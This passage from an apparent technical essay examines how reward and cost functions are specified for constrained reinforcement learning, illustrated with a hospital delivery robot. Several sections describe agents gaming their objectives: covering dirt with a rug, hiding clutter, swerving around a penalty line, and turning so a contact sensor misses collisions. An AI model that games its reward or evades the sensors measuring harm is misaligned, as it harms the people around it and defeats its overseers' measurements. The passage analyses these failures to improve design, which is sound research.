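The preference for few rules does not remove the ambiguity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that different constraints can explain the same path equally well. The smallest set contains the rules that reduced the expert's reward, so it can miss a rule that the expert had nothing to gain by breaking. For example, if a porter's deliveries never lead past the operating theatre, the porter's routes provide no evidence that the theatre is off limits, and a robot that learns from them might drive straight through it to make a delivery on the far side.

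Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether the expert was obeying a rule or weighing a penalty against the reward. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, a route through a ward returns 10 points, a route around it returns 9, and the expert goes around. This choice fits both a ban on entering the ward and a penalty of 1.5 points for entering it. In another building, where the route around returns only 8 points, a robot with the ban would still go around, but a robot with the penalty would go through, because 10 − 1.5 is more than 8. The ban is right if the patients have weak immune systems, while the penalty may be right if the expert only wanted to avoid some noise.

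The ambiguity gets worse if the reward is also unknown. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints could produce the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally assume a known reward. Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the main task is often easy to write as a reward, while the things to avoid are harder to specify. Their argument seems reasonable when the task is to reach a hospital ward, but less so when it is to look after a patient.

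*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not assume that the demonstrators' rewards are known. If two porters each stay within a limit on average contacts, a robot that copies one or the other at random will too. The paper uses this kind of reasoning to build a set of policies and prove that they are safe. It also proves that inverse reinforcement learning cannot offer the same guarantee. The hospital would still have to know that the porters' behaviour was safe.

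### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another approach keeps the handwritten reward but does not take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{true return when the robot follows }\tilde r\right]\right)$$

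Here r̃ is the written reward, r* is the true one, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The expectation covers only the training environment. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The designer has not thought of lava, and the training map contains none. Rewards that give −10, 0 or +10 points for lava would all produce the same behaviour on that map, so the written reward doesn't show which of them the designer would want. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward will treat lava as −10 and go around it.

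Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps with 5% lava. Robots that used their method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. For robots using the method, the sorting made it harder to infer which rewards fitted the intended behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

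In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training but different readings of lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The written reward used one sensor, but a reward that used the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore went to the target that both sensors identified.

This approach makes a robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a giant pot of gold, as well as dangerous ones. The designer also has to choose a baseline for the robot to compare its worst cases with. If the baseline is staying at the start, a very uncertain robot will not move. Typical behaviour in training was the best baseline in the experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The experiments used a simulated designer and rewards that were weighted sums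 of features, so they do not show how well the method handles people's mistakes.

The same reasoning could apply to a separate cost. If the hospital tested its contact cost only in corridors without oxygen tubes, a cost of zero for driving over a tube is weak evidence that doing so is harmless. But the robot can be uncertain about tubes only if its sensors distinguish them from bare floor. It would often be better for the robot to ask than to avoid everything unfamiliar. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the method by having the designer answer questions about candidate rewards.

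### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons ask less of people than demonstrations do. A nurse who could not drive the robot can still watch two recorded runs and choose the better one. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability of choosing run A over run B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where *R* is the return under the learned reward. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until these predictions fit people's choices. The designer does not have to write any weights, but has to choose the runs, the judges and the question to ask them. A policy can still exploit errors in the result, as the experiments on over-optimisation showed.

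To learn a cost, researchers ask people which run is safer and fit a model that gives safer runs lower costs. The comparisons depend only on the differences between costs, so costs of 0, 1 and 5 for three runs predict the same choices as costs of 10, 11 and 15. Adding 10 to every run's reward would not change which policy is best, but adding 10 to every run's cost can change which runs stay within a limit. With a limit of 8, all three runs are acceptable under the first set of costs and none are under the second.

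*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore also collects a label for whether each run is safe. It sets the learned limit at zero, so safe runs should have costs of zero or less and unsafe runs positive costs.

Even with these labels, the learned cost can be too low for the worst runs. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. If the learned cost of the bad run is only 50, every run is still ranked correctly, but the average drops to 14, so the policy appears safe. Comparisons do little to correct this because, under the formula, people choose the safer run almost as often when the costs differ by 5 (99.3% of the time) as when they differ by 10 (99.995%). Li, Ruan and Geng argue that such extreme runs are common in safety problems because one collision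 often leads to more.

To fix this, they push the cost of every unsafe run above a positive margin instead of just above zero. In a task called Goal, where a simulated robot had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, a margin of 0.1 left the true cost at 27.5, above the limit of 20. A margin of 1 lowered it to 18.5, and a margin of 2 lowered it to 16.5 with some loss of return. While the policy trains, the method adjusts the margin so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that the judges label unsafe.

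With a margin of 1, the agent's return in this task was 23.4, almost the same as the 23.5 of an agent trained on the true cost. An agent trained with the standard comparison model exceeded the limit, with a cost of 27.0. The method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) overestimated costs when it learned from judgements of whole runs, and its agent had a cost of 8.2 but a return of only 5.8.

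These results are weaker evidence about learning from people than they seem, because a program supplied the judgements for the robots, using the true cost and its limit. The recorded runs also came from an agent that had already trained on the true cost. The experiment shows that the method can recover a cost that somebody has already written. In a further test, the new method's cost was closer to the true cost than the standard model's when 10% of the labels were wrong, but not when 30% were.

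### One limit for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng gave harder tasks higher limits. To test this choice, they repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. In Push, the robot had to move a box to a target, and in Button it had to press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. The table shows the returns:

| Task and limit | Trained on the true cost | Trained on the learned cost |
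|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 | 3.20 |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 | 8.73 |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

Returns collapsed even for the agents that trained on the true cost, so errors in the learned cost cannot be the cause. With a perfectly learned cost, someone would still have to choose its limit.

The researchers raised the limits for harder tasks to tell good algorithms from bad ones. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a hospital could not justify more collisions to patients because their ward is crowded. If nurses label runs as safe or unsafe, their labels set the limit, and the nurses probably won't know how many deliveries a stricter one would prevent.

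Developers have applied the same split to language models. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the developers train a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a cost model on the harmlessness choices. Li, Ruan and Geng tested their method on a small Llama model, using comparisons made by people. Their method won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons judged by another language model, while the standard version won 76.5%.

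*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for learning such constraints from data because they are complex and depend on context, so they are hard to write by hand. People usually still choose the limit, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "user-specified". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training to check, with high confidence, that a model meets its cost constraint. This guards against a model passing by luck, but testing more answers will not reveal a kind of harm that the cost model does not detect.

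### Functions written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as computer code. Eureka, a 2023 system for robot control, gives the model the source code of the robot's environment and asks it for candidate rewards. It then trains robots on the candidates and uses the results to improve the rewards, though somebody still has to define what counts as a good result.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, did something similar for costs. Their procedure has five steps:

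1. People describe the task and the safety requirement, and supply the original reward and cost as examples.
2. The language model writes several cost functions, and people add some imperfect ones of their own.
3. A program removes code that does not run, and a person rejects functions that clearly contradict the requirement.
4. The system trains an agent briefly on each remaining function and scores the results.
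5. It combines the functions, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and asks the model for new ones.

The language model also writes the scoring function. The resulting "cost" is a penalty within the reward, not a separate cost with a limit. The system uses a score to set the penalty's weight, so people don't have to choose it, but the safety of the trained agent then depends on that score.

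Wang and colleagues tested the system on one simulated task, in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards at fixed locations. An agent that ignored costs had a hazard exposure rate of 22%. With one model-written scoring function and a full evaluation, the rate fell to zero and the agent always reached the goal. With another, the rate was 1.3%, but the agent reached the goal only 86.7% of the time. The same language model wrote both functions, so somebody had to compare the results and choose between them.

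In a prompt from *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), people describe what is unsafe and what the robot can observe, then ask the language model for a function that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 for a safe one. They also ask it to be "a little more conservative" and count some near misses as unsafe. People thus choose the kind of harm and the direction of caution but leave the model to set the distance at which a near miss begins. For the hospital robot, that distance could determine whether it can pass a bed in a narrow corridor.

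*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that language models can write rewards that sound plausible but are wrong or unsafe. It suggests having a second model or a formal checker inspect each reward function, or allowing only functions that fit a safe template. It also says that safety-critical uses will need stronger guarantees. A checker could have caught the fault that led the care robot to press too hard on a patient's arm only if someone had specified that force on the arm mattered, or the checker had inferred it.

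The same questions apply to rubrics for language models, which are written in plain English. A model can draft the criteria and their weights, but a negative weight is only a penalty, and points from other criteria can outweigh it. Under the medical rubric from the opening section, an answer that recommends an ambulance (5), asks about other medicines (3) and names a dose without knowing the patient's weight (−4) scores 4/8, while an answer that only asks about other medicines scores 3/8. If naming a dose in this way is never acceptable, the developer has to forbid it with a separate constraint, however well the model wrote the criteria.

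### How well non-experts can state an objective

All these methods need some instruction from people, many of whom will not be engineers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways for non-experts to give it. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the drop-off point". A reward was a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

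Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour shown. Two smaller or simpler variants followed, with new participants. In one, the videos also showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, people worked only on the suitcase task and scored facts without linking them to actions.

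| Version | Participants | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos showed facts becoming false | 5 | 27% | 33% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 33% | 33% |

Most mistakes in the goals came from people describing the process instead of the result. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. Clearer videos reduced these errors far more than switching from goals to rewards did, though five participants are too few for a precise comparison.

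People still preferred goals. In the main study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward, and 87% found goals easier. Another 15 people chose which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

Rani and colleagues had expected participants to leave things out, but participants more often included too much. This is a reason for some optimism about non-experts. However, the interface listed every relevant fact, usually six or seven, so participants could hardly forget one such as the drip stand. Nothing in the tasks happened by chance, and the study did not ask anyone to write a separate cost or choose its limit.

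### What people still choose

When a reward or cost function is learned, the designer's main job is to choose the evidence it is learned from. The hospital has to decide which porters the robot should imitate and which corridors they should work in. It also has to decide what to ask people, because nurses who watch the same two runs may choose the faster one when asked which is better and the slower one when asked which is safer. Patients may answer differently from nurses, and averaging their answers gives the larger group more influence without settling which group should have more. A cost also needs a limit, whether somebody states it as a number or leaves it implicit in labels of "safe" and "unsafe".

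Most people find these choices easier than choosing a weight. A nurse can judge a near miss without knowing what a point of reward is, and the hospital can correct a mistake by adding an example of it. Examples can also teach a rule that the designer would not have thought to write, such as keeping away from the lion's bridge. The drawback is that the hospital can no longer read the reward function. Anyone can see that a handwritten penalty for bumps is 25 points, but a neural network trained on thousands of comparisons has no line where the penalty is written.

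Even a good judge can assess only what the recordings show. A nurse watching a video of the corridor will see the robot brake hard at a corner, but not the blood cells bursting in the sample it is carrying.

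## Is defining costs the same problem as defining rewards?

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, write that defining informative costs "has the same issues as designing rewards", because it is hard to quantify the risk around unsafe states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also compare the two, and Wang and colleagues formalized the comparison. In their "cost design problem", modelled on an existing definition for rewards, the designer looks for the cost function whose trained policy scores highest on what people want. The definition takes that score as given, but somebody has to supply it.

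Spelled out, the comparison is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cost function, like a reward function, requires somebody to choose which attributes count, on what scale, how they add up over a run, and where acceptable behaviour ends.
2. The knowledge that designers lack when they write a reward is also missing when they write a cost.
3. Agents exploit errors in costs as they exploit errors in rewards.
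4. Therefore, separating the cost from the reward moves the difficulty without removing it.

If "cost" only means reward with the sign reversed, defining costs is trivially the same problem as defining rewards. Whether the problems are the same is debatable when the cost is a separate signal with its own limit.

### Choosing the weights of a quadratic cost

Control engineers have been writing cost functions for decades, so their experience shows which choices a cost requires. One of their standard methods, the linear quadratic regulator, minimises

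$$J=\int_0^\infty \left(x^{\top}Qx+u^{\top}Ru\right)dt$$

Here *x* lists how far the system is from where it should be, *u* lists the control inputs, and the matrices *Q* and *R* contain the weights. Once the engineer has chosen the weights, a computer can find the best controller almost instantly.

Suppose the hospital robot should stay in the middle of its lane. Let *x* be its sideways distance from the middle and *u* its sideways speed, with weights *q* and *r*. The best controller is then

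$$u=-\sqrt{q/r}\;x$$

A common way to choose the weights is Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of the quantity it multiplies. If the hospital accepts distances up to 0.5 metres and speeds up to 1 metre per second, *q* is 4 and *r* is 1. A robot half a metre off course then moves back at 1 metre per second. If this alarms patients and the hospital lowers the acceptable speed to 0.25 metres per second, *r* becomes 16 and the robot moves back at 0.25 metres per second.

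Both controllers are optimal, each for its own cost. *LQR based improved discrete PID controller design* (2013) points out that every choice of weights produces a controller that minimizes the cost defined by those weights, but that controller may still perform badly. The paper uses a search algorithm to find better weights, and the algorithm needs another measure of performance to guide it.

The "acceptable" values in Bryson's rule aren't limits either. When the robot is 0.5 metres off course, the distance term is 1, and at 0.7 metres it is 1.96. The larger distance has a higher cost but is still allowed.

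Hespanha writes in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that Bryson's rule usually gives good results but is often only the starting point for trial and error. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) has a recent example, a controller for a two-wheeled balancing machine. After applying the rule, the controller's designers multiplied the weights on the four state variables by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1, and the weight on the motor voltage by 250. Bryson's rule makes the largest acceptable value of every quantity count equally, but with these multipliers the largest acceptable voltage counts 2,500 times as much as the largest acceptable value of the fourth variable.

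*Multi-Objective Design of State Feedback Controllers Using Reinforced Quantum-Behaved Particle Swarm Optimization* (2016) describes the traditional method, in which an expert adjusts weights by intuition and then refines them. Mirkin warns students in the lecture slides *Control Theory* that "no performance index can reflect all our requirements" and recommends treating optimisation as a design tool rather than the goal.

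The weights can sometimes come from physics. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) weights each part of a tiny device's motion by its mechanical energy, which gives sensible defaults with less manual tuning. This works because energy is a common unit for position and speed. The user still chooses the weight on control effort, and bruises and late medicine have no common unit like energy.

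When engineers cannot write down what good performance is, they can ask an expert to compare runs. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned a quadratic cost from such comparisons for a simulated system of three masses joined by springs. A program stood in for the expert and compared runs using a quadratic cost it already had. The best learned cost led to performance only about 1% worse than that original cost, but the test doesn't show how well the method works when nobody can write the preference down.

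These quadratic costs put the whole task into one sum, so they are rewards with the sign reversed. Engineers have trouble with the weights, which shows that calling the function a cost doesn't make it easier to write. A separate safety cost requires fewer choices. If each contact adds 1 to a cost that has its own limit, doubling both the amount per contact and the limit changes nothing, so the designer doesn't have to choose a scale.

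The designer still has to decide what the cost counts. Suppose the robot leans on one patient for ten seconds in one run, and brushes against ten people for a second each in another. Counting seconds of contact gives both runs a cost of 10, while counting separate contacts gives them costs of 1 and 10. The designer also has to set a limit on the cost, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that choosing one takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment.

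### A cleaning robot with a rug

Defining a cost requires some factual knowledge. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a machine with a damaged actuator, a part that moves the machine. Engineers who knew about the damage would put a higher weight on using that actuator. Engineers who didn't know would choose the wrong weight, whether they called the function a cost or a reward.

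*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides an unusually exact test of what a designer has to know. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

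Osei first trained a robot on the sensor's count, with a potential-based bonus to guide it towards dirt and the bin. After 500 runs of training, it covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. A piece of dirt that no longer shows on the sensor must have met one of three fates:

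| What happened to the dirt | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivered it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picked it up but never delivered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals over any run. If the cost can never exceed some number *K*, the true reward is always at least the proxy reward minus *K*.

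Osei trained a second robot for 800 runs with a fixed penalty of 2 points per unit of cost, rather than a limit. The robot delivered two pieces of dirt and covered none. It also had help from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot.

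The totals satisfy the equation for both robots (2 = 0 + 2 for the first and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second). Two other details in the paper don't fit these totals. Osei reports a final sensor count of 23 for both robots, but they started from the same count and gained different amounts. Osei also writes that the second robot never abandoned dirt, but a cost of 1 without any covering means it ended the run with dirt on board.

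Rearranging the equation shows how much the designer had to know:

$$\text{true reward}=\text{proxy reward}-\text{cost}$$

Anyone who could write this cost could have written a correct reward by subtracting it from the proxy. Osei could write it because both exploits were already known. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, which nobody had anticipated. Each piece hidden there would add 1 to the proxy reward and nothing to the true reward or the cost, so the equation would no longer hold. Covering dirt would earn 1 point and lose 2, while hiding it under the cupboard would earn 1 point, the same as delivering it, and usually sooner. The robot could hide all four pieces there and stay within a cost limit of zero. Osei acknowledges that the equation depends on every piece of dirt having one of the three listed fates.

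This supports the premise about missing knowledge, but only for costs meant to correct a faulty reward. Other costs can depend on knowledge the designer does have. The hospital knows its robot shouldn't run into patients, even if it doesn't know how many seconds of delay would justify a bruise.

### Whether a limit stops the pressure

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In some, the system gamed its training signal, and in others it broke a constraint the developers had meant the environment to impose. The researchers say their categories overlap. They describe a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Its designer could blame either a reward that counts the wrong thing or a missing rule against hiding things.

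Agents also exploit loopholes in explicit penalties. For example, some simulated cars trained by Sisask and colleagues avoided the red-light penalty by swerving around the line that triggered it.

Costs might be exploited less than rewards because training keeps pushing a reward higher but has no reason to lower a cost that is already within its limit. Roy and colleagues point out that the penalty weight on a constraint falls once the constraint is satisfied, which lets training concentrate on the rest of the task. If a proxy causes harm because training pushes it too far, a limit should prevent much of that harm.

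This would help a lot in the promptness example. The true value was highest, at 12.5, when promptness was 5, but a robot rewarded for promptness kept increasing it until the true value was −10. If the hospital instead required a promptness of at least 5 and gave no reward for more, the robot would have no reason to go beyond 5. Even a poorly chosen limit would do little damage here, since stopping at 3 or 7 gives a true value of 12.1.

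But the task usually still includes a reward for something else, and the agent will cause as much harm as the limit allows whenever doing so earns more. In the earlier example with two routes and a limit of 0.1 collisions, the best policy took the fast route a third of the time, returned 7.33 points and caused exactly 0.1 collisions.

Now suppose the robot learns to turn its side towards people, where its contact sensor detects only one collision in three. It can then take the fast route every time and earn 10 points with 0.1 recorded collisions, although it causes 0.3. The penalty that matched the limit was 13.3 points per collision, and the robot gains that much whether it avoids a collision or keeps it from being recorded. The 0.2 unrecorded collisions therefore account for the extra 2.67 points.

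If the best policy would stay well within the limit anyway, the matching price is zero and the agent gains nothing by evading the sensor. Designers can therefore treat a high price on a constraint during training as a warning that the agent has a lot to gain from any flaw in how the cost is measured.

### Mistakes that attract and mistakes that fail to repel

Mistakes in rewards and costs have different effects, depending on their direction:

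| Mistake | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The reward is too high for some behaviour | The agent seeks out that behaviour |
| The cost omits a harm | The agent causes the harm whenever it helps to earn reward |
| The cost is too high for something harmless | The agent takes long detours or does nothing |

Suppose the robot can choose from 100 routes, and the designer makes one serious mistake about a route picked at random. If the mistake adds 20 points to the route's reward, the robot will take that route every time. If the mistake leaves an injury out of the route's cost, the robot will take that route only if it has the highest reward of all the routes within the cost limit. That happens about 1 time in 100 if every route is equally likely to be the best. The two mistakes have different effects because a cost that is never negative can rule out a route but can't add to its reward.

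This is an advantage for costs, but 1 in 100 is too optimistic because mistakes in a cost are not randomly distributed. A route often saves time because it goes close to people or over something fragile. Penalizing one harm can also push an agent towards another. In Osei's grid, a penalty for using the rug would make the cupboard more attractive by comparison.

An overstated cost is usually easier to notice than an omitted one. If the robot's cost counts every open door as a collision, deliveries stop and somebody soon complains. If the cost omits damage to blood samples, deliveries still arrive on time, and the laboratory may attribute the damage to something else. A designer who responds only to complaints will therefore keep relaxing the cost and seldom add a missing harm to it.

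Control theory has an extreme example of a cost that omits a harm. Hespanha warns that if the quadratic cost leaves out part of an unstable system, it can stay very small "even though the state might be exploding". For a linear system with a known model, engineers can check for this before they build anything, using a mathematical condition called detectability. They have no such check for a hospital robot, because nobody has a complete model of what it could do to the people there.

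### Short rules and outside standards

A rule against some behaviour can be much shorter than a description of the task. The designers of the balancing machine adjusted five weights by hand, but their limit on the motor was a single range, from −2.2 to 2.2 volts. Such rules may also need less revision. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) explains that in many applications of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, engineers keep the constraints fixed to preserve safety guarantees. They may still need to adjust the cost weights as conditions change. This fits Ray and colleagues' expectation that safety costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards.

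A voltage limit is easy to write because voltage is one number that a circuit can measure. "Do not hurt anyone" is just as short in English, but in code it requires a way to recognise people, pain and perhaps fright. Even a perfect rule covers only the harm it names, and a robot can do harm in countless ways, so the list of rules could be long even if each rule is short.

For some harms, an outside standard already sets limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, gives limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The hospital could use these instead of writing its own definition of a dangerous contact, but a designer has nothing comparable for the value of a prompt delivery. Outside standards are a strong reason to reject a general claim that costs are as hard to write as rewards, because they supply both the boundary and a justification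 for it.

But they cover only harms common enough to have been standardised, and each was written for particular conditions. A limit meant for workers may be too high for a frail patient. There is no standard for how often a robot may startle someone at night, so the hospital would have to decide that itself.

A separate cost removes the need to decide how much task reward an instance of harm is worth. This can help a lot, since Roy and colleagues tried 343 combinations of penalties and found no good one. But they also warn that cost functions can take any form, which again allows unforeseen behaviour.

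The original reward still has to be right about everything the cost doesn't cover. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* presents constrained problems as a promising alternative where reward design is difficult, especially for safety. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. The hospital robot that paced up and down the corridor for 240 points touched nobody, so even a perfectly defined cost for contact would not have stopped it.

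### Harms that are too rare to learn from

A cost that only records whether harm occurred is easy to understand but gives an agent little to learn from. If a robot hits someone once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 training runs contain only about ten examples, and they become rarer as the robot improves. An agent receives a sparse reward for success more often as it improves. Collecting more examples of success is also usually harmless, but the robot has to hit someone to produce each new example of a collision.

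Marchesini and colleagues tried to reduce the number of collisions an agent needs. Their method checks what the policy would do near an unsafe state:

1. Mark out a region around the unsafe state and name the action that would be dangerous there.
2. Pick situations at random from the region.
3. Run the policy on each of them and record which action it chooses.
4. Subtract a penalty based on the share of situations in which it chooses the dangerous one.

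If a policy would drive the robot forward in 30 of 100 sampled positions just in front of a wall, the share is 0.3, even though the robot has hit nothing. In simulated navigation tasks, policies trained with this penalty collided far less often than those trained with yes-or-no costs, and still earned good returns.

A person has to supply the extra information by specifying how large the region is and which action is dangerous in it. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when the agent's dynamics are unknown. Their method can add a region automatically, but only after an unsafe event. The added region has a fixed size and covers only the action that caused the event, so the method can't detect when several actions would be dangerous in the same place. The designer avoids most of the collisions by supplying knowledge that a yes-or-no cost would not need.

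### How far the comparison extends to risk

Risk estimates share several of these faults. Like a cost function, a risk estimate counts only the harms included in it. Overestimating risk can keep a useful robot out of service. If a policy's risk is underestimated, whoever is choosing between policies may pick it for that reason, much as an agent pursues an overstated reward.

Suppose the hospital tests 50 policies for 100 runs each, and every policy really has a 1% chance of an accident per run. Each policy has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing its test without an accident, so about 18 of the 50 will have a perfect record. The hospital will choose one of these and underestimate its risk, even though every test was run correctly.

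Here, however, the hospital can find out that it was wrong. If it runs the chosen policy another 1,000 times, it should expect about ten accidents. Any estimate of how often something happens can be checked this way, given enough observations.

For very rare harms, analysts can sometimes check the parts of an estimate instead of the whole. Suppose a serious injury requires the brakes to fail while somebody is in the way, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. Confirming this directly would take about 3 million runs without an injury, but about 3,000 runs without a brake failure are enough to bound the brakes' failure rate at 1 in 1,000. The estimate depends on the assumption of independence, which would be wrong if the robot brakes more often in crowded corridors and wears its brakes out faster there.

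No number of runs can show whether a bruise is as bad as a minute's delay, or how much extra weight the worst cases should get. The hospital can survey its patients, check their answers for contradictions and see whether they choose differently after a week with the robot. These checks would give good evidence of what patients want, but the hospital would still have to decide whose wishes count when patients and nurses disagree.

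Reward and cost functions also contain both sorts of claim. An engineer with a padded dummy can test in an afternoon whether the bumper detects 95% of contacts, but that test can't settle whether a brushed sleeve should count as a contact.
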